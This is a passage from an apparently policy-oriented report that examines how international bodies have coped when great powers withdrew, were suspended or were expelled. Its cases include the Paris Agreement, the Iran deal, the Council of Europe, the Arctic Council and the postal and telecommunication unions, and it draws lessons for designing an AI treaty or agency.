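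Other governments have tried to lead. China, the EU and Canada hosted climate ministers in Brussels in June 2026, and China's environment minister said there that some countries' absence would not slow the process, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). But an absent power can still interfere. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against supporters of a plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan.

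### The climate convention and the IPCC

The United States remains a party to the underlying climate convention until February 2027, but it already behaves like a non-member. It has stopped paying its dues, and in 2025 it failed to report its emissions. Outsiders can estimate its carbon dioxide emissions fairly accurately from energy statistics, as long as the government keeps publishing them. Emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate.

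Philanthropists led by Michael Bloomberg have promised to cover the missing dues. An AI agency should be wary of such funding, because the private donors most able to replace a great power's dues might be the companies the agency had to inspect, or people who had made their money from them.

Leaving the convention also makes it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join. A future president would have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days, and then Paris, which takes another 30. The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0 in 1992. The law professors Jean Galbraith and Oona Hathaway think this approval still stands, while the climate researcher Joanna Depledge thinks a new Senate vote would be necessary and sees no way for the United States to return. No court has decided the question. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, has said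 the United States could still return, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*.

The IPCC, which assesses climate science, has no exit procedure. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so the United States can only stop participating. It missed both plenary meetings in 2025 and nominated no authors for the next set of reports. NASA also ended its contract for the office supporting one of the panel's three working groups.

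American scientists have mostly found other ways to take part. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors from American institutions working on the next reports, and universities and foundations have been raising money for their travel. The panel has kept much of their expertise, although the US government has lost its say over the wording of the reports. The financial loss may be harder to absorb, since the United States has given about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. Other countries gave more when the United States cut its funding in 2017, but by October 2025 the panel was warning of an accelerating decline in contributions.

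A scientific panel on AI could keep university researchers in the same way, but this would be harder if the people who knew most about frontier models worked for companies that could forbid them to share what they knew.

### Which of the remaining parties has to gain

The Iran nuclear deal is a difficult case for the view that a treaty survives when the remaining members still benefit from it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States left in May 2018, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China all wanted the deal to continue. Together they had far more money than they needed to sustain it.

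But the United States could take away Iran's reward from outside the deal. It restored its sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms pulled out. European governments created a special payment channel, which completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year and then began to break them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the deal allowed. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions the deal had lifted.

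Each party whose cooperation the others need must therefore gain, or the others must be able to compensate it, even if the remaining parties gain as a group. European governments, for example, could not make companies risk their American business to trade with Iran.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory, failed in a similar way. After the United States left in November 2020, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still photograph Russia. Russia wanted guarantees that those allies would not pass the images to Washington, did not get them, and left in December 2021. The 32 remaining members can still fly over one another, but most of them are allies that had joined mainly to watch Russia.

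The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, but NATO members kept applying the treaty among themselves for another sixteen years, even though it no longer applied to the country they feared most. They suspended it only when Russia formally withdrew in November 2023. They may have kept applying it in the hope that Russia would return, and the limits were easy to meet because most of their forces were well below them.

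The revised TPP fits the explanation best. Its eleven members benefit from lower tariffs among themselves whatever the United States does, and outsiders do not get the same access. Kyoto fits less well because its members paid to cut emissions while everyone, including the United States, shared the benefits. On a narrow calculation of national interest, it should have collapsed, but European governments evidently also valued leadership on climate change and expected later agreements to build on the protocol.

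If those motives also count as gains, almost any surviving treaty would confirm the explanation. A fair test would estimate each party's gains before the exit and check whether the estimates predicted who stayed. The burden of staying also matters. Governments can remain in the Paris Agreement while promising very little, which helps to explain why no other government followed the United States out and makes their staying weaker evidence of commitment.

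On this evidence, an AI treaty would hold together best if it gave its members benefits that outsiders could not get, such as access to safety research or automatic acceptance of one another's safety tests. As with limits on tanks, the remaining members might keep limits on AI training for a while after a rival left, but mainly if those limits barely restricted them.

### Monitoring without a treaty in force

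The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, because all 44 states named in an annex must ratify it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection.

The signatories nevertheless built most of the treaty's monitoring network. It now has about 300 working stations, which record seismic waves, sounds and radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Russia remained a signatory when it revoked its ratification, and its stations kept sending data afterward, as it had said they would.

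Russia had been less cooperative while it was still a ratifying state. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several of the country's radiation stations stopped transmitting data that might have revealed something embarrassing. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary.

A network spread over many countries limits the damage from such gaps, because stations outside Russia could still detect a large underground test there. AI monitors would need similar sources outside the country they were watching, such as records of chip sales or satellite images of data centres. These could reveal that a large data centre existed, but an inspection would show much more about what models it was training.

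## Case history: European and Arctic bodies without Russia since 2022

Russia chose to leave its arms control treaties, but in several European and Arctic bodies the other members acted first. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they expelled it from the Council of Europe, suspended it from some regional bodies, and stopped working with it in the Arctic Council, whose rules gave them no way to remove it. The members of an AI agency would face a similar decision if they caught a great power secretly training a banned model.

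### How removing a member differs from losing one

A state chooses to withdraw, but the other members decide whether to suspend or expel it. A suspended state loses its vote or its place at meetings, usually until it meets some condition, while an expelled state loses its membership. Good Authority counts 101 suspensions from formal international organizations between 1939 and 2022, including the few permanent expulsions. Almost 70% followed coups, serious election irregularities or other political backsliding. Nearly 80% of the suspended states returned, compared with about half of those that withdrew, perhaps because most suspensions come with stated conditions for readmission. But powerful states are less likely to be suspended, so these figures are a poor guide to what a great power would do.

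| Body | What the other members did | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Suspended Russia in February 2022 and expelled it in March | Gave notice of withdrawal the day before its expulsion |
| Council of the Baltic Sea States | Suspended Russia in March 2022 | Withdrew in May 2022 |
| Barents Euro-Arctic Council | Suspended work with Russia in March 2022 | Withdrew in September 2023 |
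| Arctic Council | Paused their own participation in March 2022 | Stayed, but later stopped paying its dues |

Suspension soon led Russia to withdraw from the Baltic and Barents councils, which deal with regional matters such as the environment and transport. Russia was due to take over the chair of the Barents council in autumn 2023 and complained that Finland had not confirmed the handover. A state that cannot take part has little reason to remain a member, so an AI agency should expect that a great power it suspends may withdraw.

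### The Council of Europe, before and after the expulsion

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, promotes human rights and democracy. People who say a member state has violated their rights can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegation's vote. Russia responded in 2017 by withholding its dues of €33 million a year, about 7% of the budget, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

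In *Berlin*, the think tank ESI calls this blackmail. Russia wanted the Assembly to make such suspensions harder and to let Russian delegates vote on the court's judges. ESI argued that the other members should cover the missing money and insist that Russia pay its debts. In 2018 the Council's secretary general, Thorbjørn Jagland, called it "completely intolerable" for a state to stay without paying, according to Ukrinform's *Council of Europe preparing alternative budget in event of Russia's exclusion*. But France and Germany arranged a deal to keep Russia in, and in June 2019 the Assembly restored Russia's rights by 118 votes to 62.

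Less than three years later Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. The Council's ministers suspended Russia the next day. On 15 March 2022 the Assembly unanimously concluded that Russia could no longer be a member, and Russia gave notice that it was leaving. The ministers expelled it on 16 March, the first time the Council had expelled a member, according to RFE/RL's *Council Of Europe Officially Expels Russia After 26 Years Of Membership*. The expulsion removed Russia about nine months sooner than its withdrawal, which would have taken effect at the end of the year. Because Russia was already leaving, the case does not show how a great power would react to expulsion if it wanted to stay.

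Russia's expulsion left a gap in the Council of Europe's budget of more than €27 million in 2022 and more than €35 million in 2023. The other 46 members covered both, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for substantial increase*. The 2023 gap equals about 13% of the ordinary budget of €264 million given in *What Financial Resources Does the Council of Europe Have or Need?*, but only 7% of the general budget, which also includes European Union grants and voluntary contributions. It averaged less than €0.8 million per remaining member.

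A similar sum had helped Russia win concessions in 2019. The other members could presumably have afforded to replace it then too, but they were much more willing to do so after the invasion. Within days of the suspension, Germany's parliament asked its government to pay more, as Agence Europe's *After Russia’s suspension, Council of Europe asks member states* reports. Members of an AI agency could reduce a large member's leverage by agreeing, before any dispute, how the others would replace its dues.

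Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court applies, for six months after its expulsion, until 16 September 2022, and the court still handles complaints about what Russia did before then (Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be a Party to the European Convention* (2022)). More than 17,000 of these complaints were pending on that date. In July 2025 the court held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014.

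The European Court of Human Rights can rule against Russia without its cooperation, but it cannot make Russia pay compensation. In June 2022 Russia passed a law ending enforcement of the court's judgments that took effect after 15 March. Successful applicants therefore get an official finding that Russia violated their rights, but they have little prospect of receiving money while that law stands.

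People in Russia lost more, because they cannot go to the court about anything their government has done since 16 September 2022. Many Russian human rights activists had opposed expulsion for this reason during the earlier dispute, according to *Russia in the Council of Europe*.

### Why the Arctic Council could not simply continue without Russia

The Arctic Council, founded in 1996, brings together the eight states with Arctic territory and six Indigenous organizations. Its expert working groups study the environment, shipping and living conditions in the far north, but the Council does not deal with military security. All eight states must agree to a decision, so the others cannot expel Russia without its consent. In March 2022, when Russia held the chair, the other seven stopped taking part, whereas in 1965 France alone had boycotted meetings of the European Economic Community.

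In June 2022 the other seven Arctic states resumed the projects that did not directly involve Russia, about 60% of the total, according to the Belfer Center's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*. Norway took over the chair in May 2023 after quiet talks with Russian officials. It then negotiated a gradual return of the working groups, which worked first by written messages and from 2024 in online meetings with experts from all eight states. In May 2025, when Denmark took over the chair, the Council approved plans for 41 projects, including the first new ones since the invasion.

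Political cooperation in the Arctic Council has not resumed. Ministers have not met since 2022, and senior officials have held no formal in-person meetings, according to the Norwegian government's *The Arctic Council*. The Danish chair, Kenneth Høegh, meets members separately or in small groups. In June 2026 he finished a trial of three consultations that included the working groups and Indigenous organizations. "It's not back to what it used to be. But it's not dead either," he told Thorsson (2026) in *Kenneth Høegh’s mission to keep the Arctic talking*.

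Online meetings are a poor substitute for meeting in person. The Belfer Center notes that they can last only a few hours before someone has to work through the night, because participants are spread across the Arctic's time zones. Internet connections in remote communities often fail, and the states and organizations that attend as observers can do little. Progress on projects has been slow and uneven.

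Russia is only one cause of these difficulties. The secretariat has lost funding, and in May 2025 the Trump administration objected to any direct reference to climate change in a joint statement. President Trump also wants to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, another member. Russia has shown its discontent too. It stopped paying its dues in 2024, according to Thorsson, and in 2025 it blocked a workshop on search and rescue.

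Russia officially says it wants the Council to resume full work and does not intend to replace it, according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026). In December 2026 a Russian academic told Sputnik that substantive dialogue was almost impossible in the near future and that Russia was not to blame. Russian state media have an interest in blaming the West, but the forecast is plausible. A Danish official, Torsten Kjølby Nielsen, told Thorsson that he did not expect the Council to function normally without a satisfactory end to the war.

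The consensus rule helped keep the Arctic Council together because nobody could vote Russia out, but it also lets Russia block any formal decision. The Belfer Center suggests using tacit approval more often, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. An AI agency could use this method for routine technical guidance when a member was absent or uninterested, but it would not help if a member were determined to object.

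Russia's geography gives it more influence than its veto does. Russia has about half of the Arctic's land and coastline, and around 60% of the world's permafrost, or permanently frozen ground. Permafrost stores large amounts of carbon and releases some as it thaws. Without Russia, the other seven members can study their own half of the Arctic, but they cannot measure how the whole region is changing.

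### How much the missing data matters

Two groups of researchers have estimated how much scientists lose without Russian field stations. In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024) examined 60 research stations, 17 of them in Russia. They used eight climate models to estimate conditions across the Arctic and checked how closely conditions at the stations matched those of the region. The table shows some of their median values.

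| | Whole Arctic | All 60 stations | The 43 stations outside Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −7.7°C | −5.3°C | −4.6°C |
| Rain and snow per year | 490 mm | 588 mm | 625 mm |
| Carbon in plants, per square metre | 0.56 kg | 0.35 kg | 0.16 kg |
| Carbon in soil, per square metre | 9.5 kg | 5.8 kg | 4.9 kg |

The stations gave a biased picture even before 2022, because most are in warmer and wetter places than the Arctic as a whole. Losing the Russian stations makes the bias worse, especially for plants, because Siberia's vast forests are no longer represented. The stations' median for plant carbon falls from 62% of the value for the whole Arctic to 29%.

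To compare whole distributions as well as medians, López-Blanco and colleagues used a measure called D:

D = the largest gap, at any value x, between the share of stations below x and the share of the Arctic below x

For example, if 40% of the Arctic were colder than −10°C but only 20% of the stations were, the gap at that temperature would be 0.2. A D of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. Without the Russian stations, D rises from 0.21 to 0.29 for rain and snow, and from 0.12 to 0.21 for carbon in plants. By comparison, the models project that if emissions stay very high, climate change will shift the distribution of rain and snow by 0.31 and that of carbon in plants by 0.21 by the end of the century.

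Losing the Russian stations increases the bias for these two variables by 0.08 or 0.09. That is about a quarter of the change projected over almost 80 years for rain and snow, and about two-fifths of it for carbon in plants. The paper overstates the effect by describing the increase as similar in size to almost 80 years of climate change. The total bias without Russian stations is about that large, but much of it existed before they were lost.

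New sites outside Russia can replace only part of the lost coverage. *Russian collaboration loss risks permafrost carbon emissions network* (Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede, 2024) covers the sites that measure carbon dioxide and methane rising from Arctic land. It estimates that the full network represented 55% of the variation in the region's ecosystems, and that this fell to 36% without the 27 Russian sites. Building 27 new sites in North America, chosen to resemble the lost ones, would raise it only to 43%. Adding more North American sites would not close the gap, because some Russian permafrost has no equivalent there.

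Some researchers are more optimistic. In Physics Today's *Permafrost is an undefined variable in the climate equation*, Homer-Dixon guesses that enough stations in Canada, Alaska and Scandinavia could help scientists estimate Siberian emissions from satellite data. Schuur and colleagues agree that satellites can help, but point out that satellites that measure greenhouse gases need sunlight, which is scarce at high latitudes for much of the year. They add that scientists need models to infer emissions from the satellites' readings.

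Both studies estimate what would happen if scientists lost all the Russian data. They do not measure the effect of the Arctic Council's pause, since governments and universities also cut ties with Russian institutions. Rees and Büntgen (2024) found in *Russian dilemma for global arctic science* that Russian Arctic researchers were already collaborating less with foreign colleagues in the decade before the invasion. Fully reopening the Council would therefore not bring back all the data.

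An AI agency could make a similar estimate before expelling a state by comparing the models and data centres its inspectors could still examine with all those it knew about. If the expelled state's laboratories trained their models in much the same way as laboratories elsewhere, tests of other models would still reveal a lot about the risks. More testing elsewhere would not help if those laboratories used secret methods, just as new stations in Canada cannot represent every kind of Siberian permafrost.

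### Whether expulsion protects an institution

The Council of Europe has coped better than the Arctic Council mainly because its work is easier to divide by country. It has lost a large part of its original task because it can no longer protect people in Russia from new abuses, but a court case against France or Poland does not depend on Russia. The remaining members could supply the judges, staff and money. By contrast, an estimate of carbon emissions from the whole Arctic is less accurate for everyone if data from half the region is missing.

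Supporters of expulsion argue that a human rights organization loses its credibility if a government can invade its neighbour and still help choose the judges. The 2019 compromise supports their case, because it brought back Russia's delegates and dues but did not restrain its government. EUobserver's *Europe's rights watchdog lifts Russia sanctions* called the compromise "a moral victory for the Kremlin". In the Arctic, Western governments likewise worry that closer contact would make Russia's conduct seem normal and weaken their efforts to isolate it.

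Opponents reply that expulsion mostly hurts people who had no part in the decision to invade. The 2019 compromise gave Russians about three more years to take new abuses to the court. The Belfer Center argues that Western governments should let Arctic experts meet in person out of self-interest, since these governments already meet Russian officials at the UN and under an Arctic fisheries agreement. David Balton, who co-wrote the argument, is a former American Arctic official and may be especially attached to the Council, but the governments' policy is inconsistent. Rees and Büntgen support isolating the Russian government but want scientists to keep up personal contacts, because trust takes years to rebuild.

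Neither keeping Russia in nor expelling it seems to have changed its behaviour in Ukraine, so the stronger arguments for expelling or keeping a member concern what each institution needs to do its work. An AI body that certified models as safe might have to expel a member that faked its test results, because the body's certificates would otherwise be worthless. An agency that inspected data centres would probably lose access to the state it most needed to watch if it expelled that state.

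Such an agency could instead take away the offender's vote and its share of benefits, such as safety research, but still require it to admit inspectors. It could also follow the European convention and keep that requirement in force for at least six months after membership ends. The offender might still refuse, as Russia has refused to carry out the court's judgments, but the other members would at least know that it might have something to hide.

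## Case history: why great powers stay in the postal and telecommunication unions

The Soviet Union left the World Health Organization in 1949 but stayed in the unions that govern international mail and radio. The United States has left UNESCO twice, but it has belonged to the postal union since 1874. One explanation is that these unions solve a different kind of problem from most institutions that great powers have left.

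### A frequency plan and a weapons limit

The political scientist Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* distinguishes two situations in which states do better by deciding together than alone. When they want to avoid the same outcome, such as interference between their radio signals, they need to coordinate. When they share a goal but each could gain by cheating, they need to collaborate.

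Suppose two neighbouring countries have to divide up radio frequencies. Either of two plans would prevent interference, but plan 1 gives country A the better channels and plan 2 gives them to country B. In each cell, the first number is the value to A and the second is the value to B.

| Frequency plan | B follows plan 1 | B follows plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A follows plan 1 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A follows plan 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

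When both countries follow plan 1, B still prefers plan 2. But if B switches alone, the two countries' signals interfere and B's result falls from 3 to 1. A would lose even more by switching. Stein calls coordination self-enforcing because neither country gains by abandoning the plan, so nobody has to enforce it.

A limit on weapons has a different structure.

| Weapons limit | B keeps the limit | B builds more |
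|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds more | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to the limit, A can raise its result from 3 to 4 by building more weapons. If B builds, A still does better by building, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both build and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. Collaboration therefore needs more formal rules, usually with inspections and penalties.

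A threat to leave can still work in the frequency example. If B switched to plan 2 alone, it would lose 2, but A would lose 3. If A believes B would do this, it does better to accept plan 2, which gives it 3, than to be left with 1. Coordination problems discourage exits but leave plenty of room for bargaining over whose plan everyone follows.

### Who pays for foreign mail

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) has 192 member countries. When someone posts a letter abroad, the post office that sends it pays the one that delivers it. These payments, called terminal dues, began in 1969. The Congressional Research Service's *Universal Postal Union to Convene an Extraordinary Congress* explains that they do not reflect the real cost of delivery. Less developed countries pay lower rates on the mail they send.

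China still paid the lower rates in 2018, when its online sellers were posting large numbers of small packages to American customers. The US government said the system cost it $300 million to $500 million a year (Larson 2019, *Global postal agency warns of 'total disruption' if US pulls out*). President Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, complained that it cost more to send a package to New York from Los Angeles than from Beijing.

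After negotiations failed, the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal on 15 October 2018. The administration said it would cancel the notice if the members solved the problem, according to *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020), an article in an American international law journal.

Leaving the Universal Postal Union (UPU) would have disrupted America's own mail. *Questions Remain on International Mail Following USPS Presentation on UPU Withdrawal* (Mailing Systems Technology, 2019) reports that the US Postal Service would no longer have been a "designated operator", so other countries would have treated its letters and parcels as cargo. It would also have lost access to the UPU's coding systems, which are used on international mail labels. Less than four months before the exit date, the Postal Service expected changes in the countries it could reach but did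 not yet know which ones.

If the United States had left the postal union, it would have had to negotiate separately with the countries that carry American mail, according to NACo's *U.S. withdrawal from international postal union creates uncertainty for county election administrators*. That could have meant up to 191 agreements, while each of the other members would have needed only one, with the United States. County officials also worried about ballots from soldiers and other Americans abroad.

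Some of these warnings came from people with a stake in the union. The UPU's head, Bishar Hussein, predicted "total disruption", and a member of a UPU working group wrote the Mailing Systems Technology article. But the Postal Service had no such reason to exaggerate, and it acknowledged that its mail might not reach every country.

### How a costly threat won a concession

The UPU's members met in Geneva in September 2019 for the third extraordinary congress in its history. On the first day they voted 78 to 57 against America's preferred plan, which would have let every country set its own rates immediately. China was among the opponents. The next day the members approved a compromise by acclamation. The United States, China and a group of European countries had worked it out, according to the letter carriers' union NALC.

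Under the compromise, countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and others could do so from 2021. UPU's *Factsheet* (2019) adds that the high-volume countries had to accept the same treatment from the countries sending them mail, and that very low-volume senders, mostly the poorest countries, would pay less. The United States' rates were still limited. They would start at 70% of domestic charges and rise by 1% a year to a cap of 80%, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. to stay in Universal Postal Union*.

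The United States cancelled its withdrawal. According to McAllister's *UPU endorses compromise to let United States set prices*, it also agreed to pay the UPU $40 million over five years for mail security. That is $8 million a year, less than 3% of the annual loss the United States had complained of. China expected its own payments to almost triple.

The threat succeeded even though leaving would have hurt the United States badly. The other members had to choose between higher rates and losing reliable mail to and from America, and most stood to lose less from higher rates. Hussein warned that the union could collapse without the United States. America's likely losses mattered mainly because they made the threat harder to believe. But Navarro said he had spent 11 months preparing for a "possible seamless exit", and the United States had recently left UNESCO.

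The threat probably sped up a reform that many members already wanted. South Africa's communications minister told the congress that the system did not work for all countries, and a Chinese delegate accepted that it needed reform. Hussein said the dispute had long troubled the union but the American threat had brought it to a head, according to TerraDaily's *US to stay in global postal union after reform deal reached*. The process normally takes four years, but the UPU finished it in less than one.

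The result was close to the second of two outcomes that Navarro had called acceptable. It changed how much countries paid one another but left the exchange of mail intact, much as a move from plan 1 to plan 2 still prevents interference. The law journal article lists three other American withdrawal notices from those years, including those for UNESCO and the INF Treaty on missiles, none of which led to a renegotiation that kept the United States in.

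### What a registered frequency is worth

European governments founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines. It now has 194 members and coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. A government that wants international protection for a transmitter notifies the ITU, which checks the frequency against its rules and enters it in a master register. Other countries must then avoid causing harmful interference to the transmitter.

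For most satellites, a government files its plans with the ITU and negotiates with governments that filed earlier for nearby orbits or the same frequencies. It normally has seven years to put the satellite into use. Earlier filings generally have priority, so a state that left would give its rivals an advantage. It could still launch satellites, but it would have no vote on future rules and a much weaker claim to protection from interference, so its satellite companies would presumably object.

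Membership also survived both world wars, partly because the union required little of its members during them. They held no general telegraph conference between 1908 and 1925, and no full conference between the 1938 meeting in Cairo and 1947. The union's small office in neutral Switzerland stayed open. A government at war had nothing to gain by resigning from an organization that could not interfere with its military communications, and it would need the organization again after the war.

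During the Cold War, the Soviet Union needed clear frequencies for its ships, aircraft and broadcasters, and it remained a member of the telecommunication union. But it also jammed Western radio stations for decades. Jamming helped the Soviet government control what its people heard, whereas interference on a shipping channel hurts everyone who uses it, including Soviet ships. The rules were self-enforcing only where the Soviet Union also wanted to avoid interference.

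### How rivals compete inside the ITU

Because members want to keep the system, they fight over who runs it and what it covers. In 2022 the American candidate for secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25, according to ITU results. In June 2025 the ITU's governing council voted 25 to 17 for Shanghai over an American bid to host the 2027 conference that will revise the radio rules, according to Communications Daily's *ITU Council Opts for a Shanghai WRC-27* (2025). The decision still needed the agreement of most member states.

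Communications Daily's *US Expected to Seek Reversal of Vote Approving China to Host Next* (2025) reports that industry observers accused China of using "heavy-handed" tactics to force that decision. They expected the United States to try to reverse it through the wider membership, not to threaten to leave.

The longest dispute has been about the Internet. Russia and China have wanted more government control of it, while the United States and its allies have defended the current system, in which governments share decisions with companies and civil society groups. Arielle Roth, a US official, opposed any move to make the ITU an Internet regulator but supported Bogdan-Martin's re-election, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026).

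The ITU's members met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 for their plenipotentiary conference, which elects the union's leaders and sets its priorities every four years. Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term and won 164 of the 173 votes (Pham 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia won the other four top posts. The United States and China both won seats on the council and on the 12-member board that settles disputes over frequencies and orbits (Alexander 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*).

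Russia won no seat on either body, which Alexander attributes to the invasion of Ukraine, but it still takes part at lower levels. According to the RCC, a regional body to which Russia belongs, three Russian experts won posts in the ITU's development working groups in November 2025, although the vetting of Russian candidates has become more contentious since 2022 (*WTDC-25 Appoints Russian Experts to Key ITU-D Leadership Posts*, 2025).

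The members also agreed to support international standards for AI, and 158 of the 179 attending states signed the final agreements. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled their disagreements over the Internet.

The United States may support the ITU partly because an American runs it. The expected response to the Shanghai vote is better evidence that the United States values membership, because it lost that vote. A stronger test would be several defeats in a row on frequencies that its satellite companies needed.

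### Technical bodies that states have left or avoided

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also seems to address a coordination problem. It sets common standards for matters such as navigation and air traffic control, and airlines suffer if countries follow different ones. Yet the Soviet Union stayed away from the 1944 Chicago conference that drew up its founding treaty and did not join until 1970.

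The Soviet Union could stay out of ICAO because it kept most of its airspace closed to foreign airlines and negotiated individual routes with other governments. Direct flights between Moscow and New York began in 1968, two years before it joined. It could also follow ICAO's published standards on those routes without being a member. The standards were useful to it, but membership added little until it wanted more international traffic and a say in the rules.

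The frequency example therefore does more to explain why a state follows a common plan than why it belongs to the organization that maintains the plan. A state suffers interference if it ignores the plan, but it may lose nothing if it follows the plan and stops paying dues. A state is more likely to remain a member when leaving also means losing something that outsiders cannot easily get, such as protection for a new satellite or the right to exchange mail on standard terms.

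The January 2026 list of bodies that the United States was to leave is consistent with this. The memorandum in the Federal Register omits the UPU, the ITU and ICAO, but it includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Tropical Timber Organization and a forum of European highway research laboratories. These bodies also do technical work, but that did not keep them off the list. The commodity groups mainly provide statistics and a place to discuss markets, and a large country can collect many of the figures itself or buy them from private analysts.

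Size could also explain the pattern. Airlines, satellite operators and online retailers can lobby for the large unions, while a study group on zinc has fewer defenders. The memorandum gives no separate reason for each body. Absence from its list also does not mean the United States will stay in a body, since it later gave notice to leave GRECO, the anti-corruption group, which was not on the list.

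Benefits reserved for members could also help to keep countries within a weapons limit. In the example, each country gains 1 by building more weapons, whatever the other does. If each country received a benefit worth more than 1 and lost it as soon as it built more, both would do better to keep the limit. The benefit would have to depend on compliance as well as membership, because a country can break the rules and remain a member, as the Soviet Union did in the ITU when it jammed foreign broadcasts. Inspectors would still have to find out who was cheating. For a limit on training powerful AI models, the benefit would also have to be worth more than the military and economic lead a state could gain by breaking the limit.

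## Evidence on overlapping institutions as insurance against an exit

Benefits reserved for members make a state less likely to leave, but don't guarantee that it will stay. Governments can also insure themselves against an exit by keeping a second institution that could take over the work. This helps only if the second institution can keep working through whatever disables the first.

### The case for duplication

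The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlapping public offices, which reformers often treat as waste, can make a government more reliable, provided that the failure of one does not damage the others. The idea comes from engineering. A car with two separate brake circuits, for example, can still stop when one leaks.

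In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) apply a similar argument to AI. They worry that the public failure of a central institution could discredit better proposals later. A decentralized system would fail as badly only if all its parts broke at once.

Keohane and Victor (2010) make a more modest claim in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. They describe climate governance as a regime complex, a loosely coupled set of separate regimes, and argue that it can adapt more easily than any comprehensive regime that governments would realistically accept. In lecture slides with the same title, Keohane (2010) adds that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better still. According to a Belfer Center summary, a regime complex has to meet standards including coherence, accountability and effectiveness, and the climate arrangements of the time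 did not meet them. Even a very adaptable regime complex can also lack backups, because it may have only one body for each job.

### Three bodies and one shared cause

Suppose that each of three bodies could do the whole job alone, and that each has a 30% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

A single agency with the same weakness would fail 30% of the time, so the two backup agencies make total failure about eleven times less likely.

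Now suppose that half of each body's risk, 15 percentage points, comes from one shared cause, such as the same state leaving all three. This event has a 15% chance of happening, and all three bodies fail when it does. In the other 85% of cases, each body fails for reasons of its own with probability q. Since its total risk is still 30%:

0.15 + 0.85 × q = 0.30, so q = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.176

chance that all three fail = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³ ≈ 0.155, or 15.5%

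Each body is as reliable as before, but all three are nearly six times as likely to fail together. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth body with the same exposure would lower the chance of losing them all only to 15.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 15%. Making one of the three independent of the state that might leave would help much more. The chance of losing all three would fall to about 5.3%, even if that body still had a 30% chance of failing.

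The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the risk real institutions share. Cihon and colleagues observe that every part would have to break at once, but this is reassuring only if the parts share little of their risk. Even if half the risk is shared, three bodies fail together about half as often as a single body fails, so the backups still reduce the risk.

### Networks with a hub

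A network can look decentralized and still depend on a few of its members. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all the nodes had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, most had only a few and a small number of hubs had very many. The paper measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes after nodes were removed.

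The network with hubs withstood random losses better. Removing 5% of its nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes, because nearly all of those removed had few links. But removing the 5% with the most links doubled the distance, and the network broke into small fragments once about 18% of the best-connected nodes had gone. The network without hubs broke up at about 28%, whether the losses were random or started with the best-connected nodes. A map of the real Internet broke up after losing about 3% of its nodes, starting with the largest hubs.

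A great power's withdrawal resembles the loss of a hub in a network, whereas withdrawals by ordinary members are more like random losses. Suppose 19 states each support one AI body and a twentieth supports all of them. Of the 20 possible exits, 19 would affect a single body, and the other would affect every body. Someone who studied past exits from such a network would probably conclude that it was very robust. This is a reason to be cautious about von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that an average exit does not endanger an organization.

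The comparison has limits. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) points out that the hub result is famous but its caveats, which experts know, have received much less attention. A threshold such as 18% means nothing for a handful of AI bodies. Internet nodes are useful because they are connected, whereas two institutes can each test AI models without contacting each other.

### Investors with more than one treaty

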